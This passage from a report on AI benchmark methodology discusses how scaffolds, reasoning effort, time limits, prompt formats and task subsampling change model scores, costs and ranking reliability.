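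On the Standard scaffold, maximum reasoning effort had the highest score and the lowest total cost of any setting, probably because a model that has understood a game finishes it in fewer moves. The scaffold also affected the cost. With a limit of $20,000, Astra could have completed the whole test at four of the six effort levels with the Provider Adapter, but at none with the Standard scaffold. ARC Prize found that, on the games Astra solved with both scaffolds at the same effort level, the adapter used 49 per cent fewer tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) and was about 3.7 times as fast.

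Time limits can change which design looks best. Patel and colleagues describe a small trial on ten industrial maintenance scenarios, in which the same Llama 4 model looked up information in two ways. With a single search, it met 50 to 68 per cent of the grading criteria in 9 to 20 seconds. With repeated searches, it met about 90 per cent, but took roughly two minutes and used 4.5 to 10 times as many tokens. A leaderboard without a time limit would rank repeated searches higher, though an engineer responding to an alarm might prefer the quicker answer.

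The benefit of a larger budget also depends on what the grader scores, because extra thinking improves some parts of the work more than others. In another trial that Patel and colleagues summarise, turning on extended reasoning raised the average time from 15.1 to 18.3 seconds over 40 scenarios. Ratings for clarity rose from 61 to 92 per cent, but the agent was no better at retrieving the right data.

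Evaluators rarely repeat runs or test a second scaffold because of the cost. By Ndzomga's figures, a typical run of the 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified cost $163, and the cost per task ranged from 8 cents to $32 depending on the agent. At that price, testing one model five times with each of two scaffolds would cost about $1,630 on this one small benchmark.

The savings from running fewer tasks could pay for some of this. The nine benchmarks in Hardy and colleagues' study cost more than $47,000 to run in full. Hardy and colleagues estimate that running about 14 tasks from each would cost $8,144 in total and give a model ranking with a reliability of about 0.71. When they drew random sets of 15 tasks per benchmark, the rankings had an average correlation of 0.93 with the full ranking. But the typical model moved about four places, and the model in first place changed in 17 per cent of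 the draws. That may be good enough for a shortlist, but a buyer choosing between the top two would need more tasks.

### Prompts and answer formats in knowledge tests

Knowledge benchmarks usually have no scaffold, but evaluators still choose the prompt wording, the answer format and the rule for extracting answers. These choices can affect scores considerably. In Chang and colleagues' study, for example, letting models answer MMLU questions freely instead of with a single letter roughly halved the gap between the models' accuracy and their users' accuracy.

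As with scaffolds, a prompt changes the ranking only if it suits some models better than others. By the formula used for agents, a ranking based on one prompt can reach a reliability of 0.9 only if the model × prompt variance is at most a ninth of the variance between models. The corresponding ratio for scaffolds is about a seventh on CORE-Bench Hard and more than half on the airline test. Hardy and colleagues studied agentic benchmarks, so their results don't show whether the ratio is smaller for prompts. It seems likely to be, because a prompt can't remove a model's memory halfway through a task, the way the ARC-AGI-3 scaffold did.

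Knowledge tests are much cheaper to repeat than agentic benchmarks. At the prices Song and colleagues estimated for Claude Sonnet 4.5, asking 500 questions with five different prompts would cost less than $50, while a single run of SWE-bench Verified would cost about $595. An evaluator can therefore average out most of the effect of prompts and chance for far less than one agentic run costs. But even a very stable ranking could be a poor guide to real work if the questions have little to do with the job.

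This advantage shrinks when evaluators give models tools for answering questions, as Artificial Analysis now does with CritPt's physics problems. The result also depends on which tools the software provides, how long the model may use them and what information carries over between calls.
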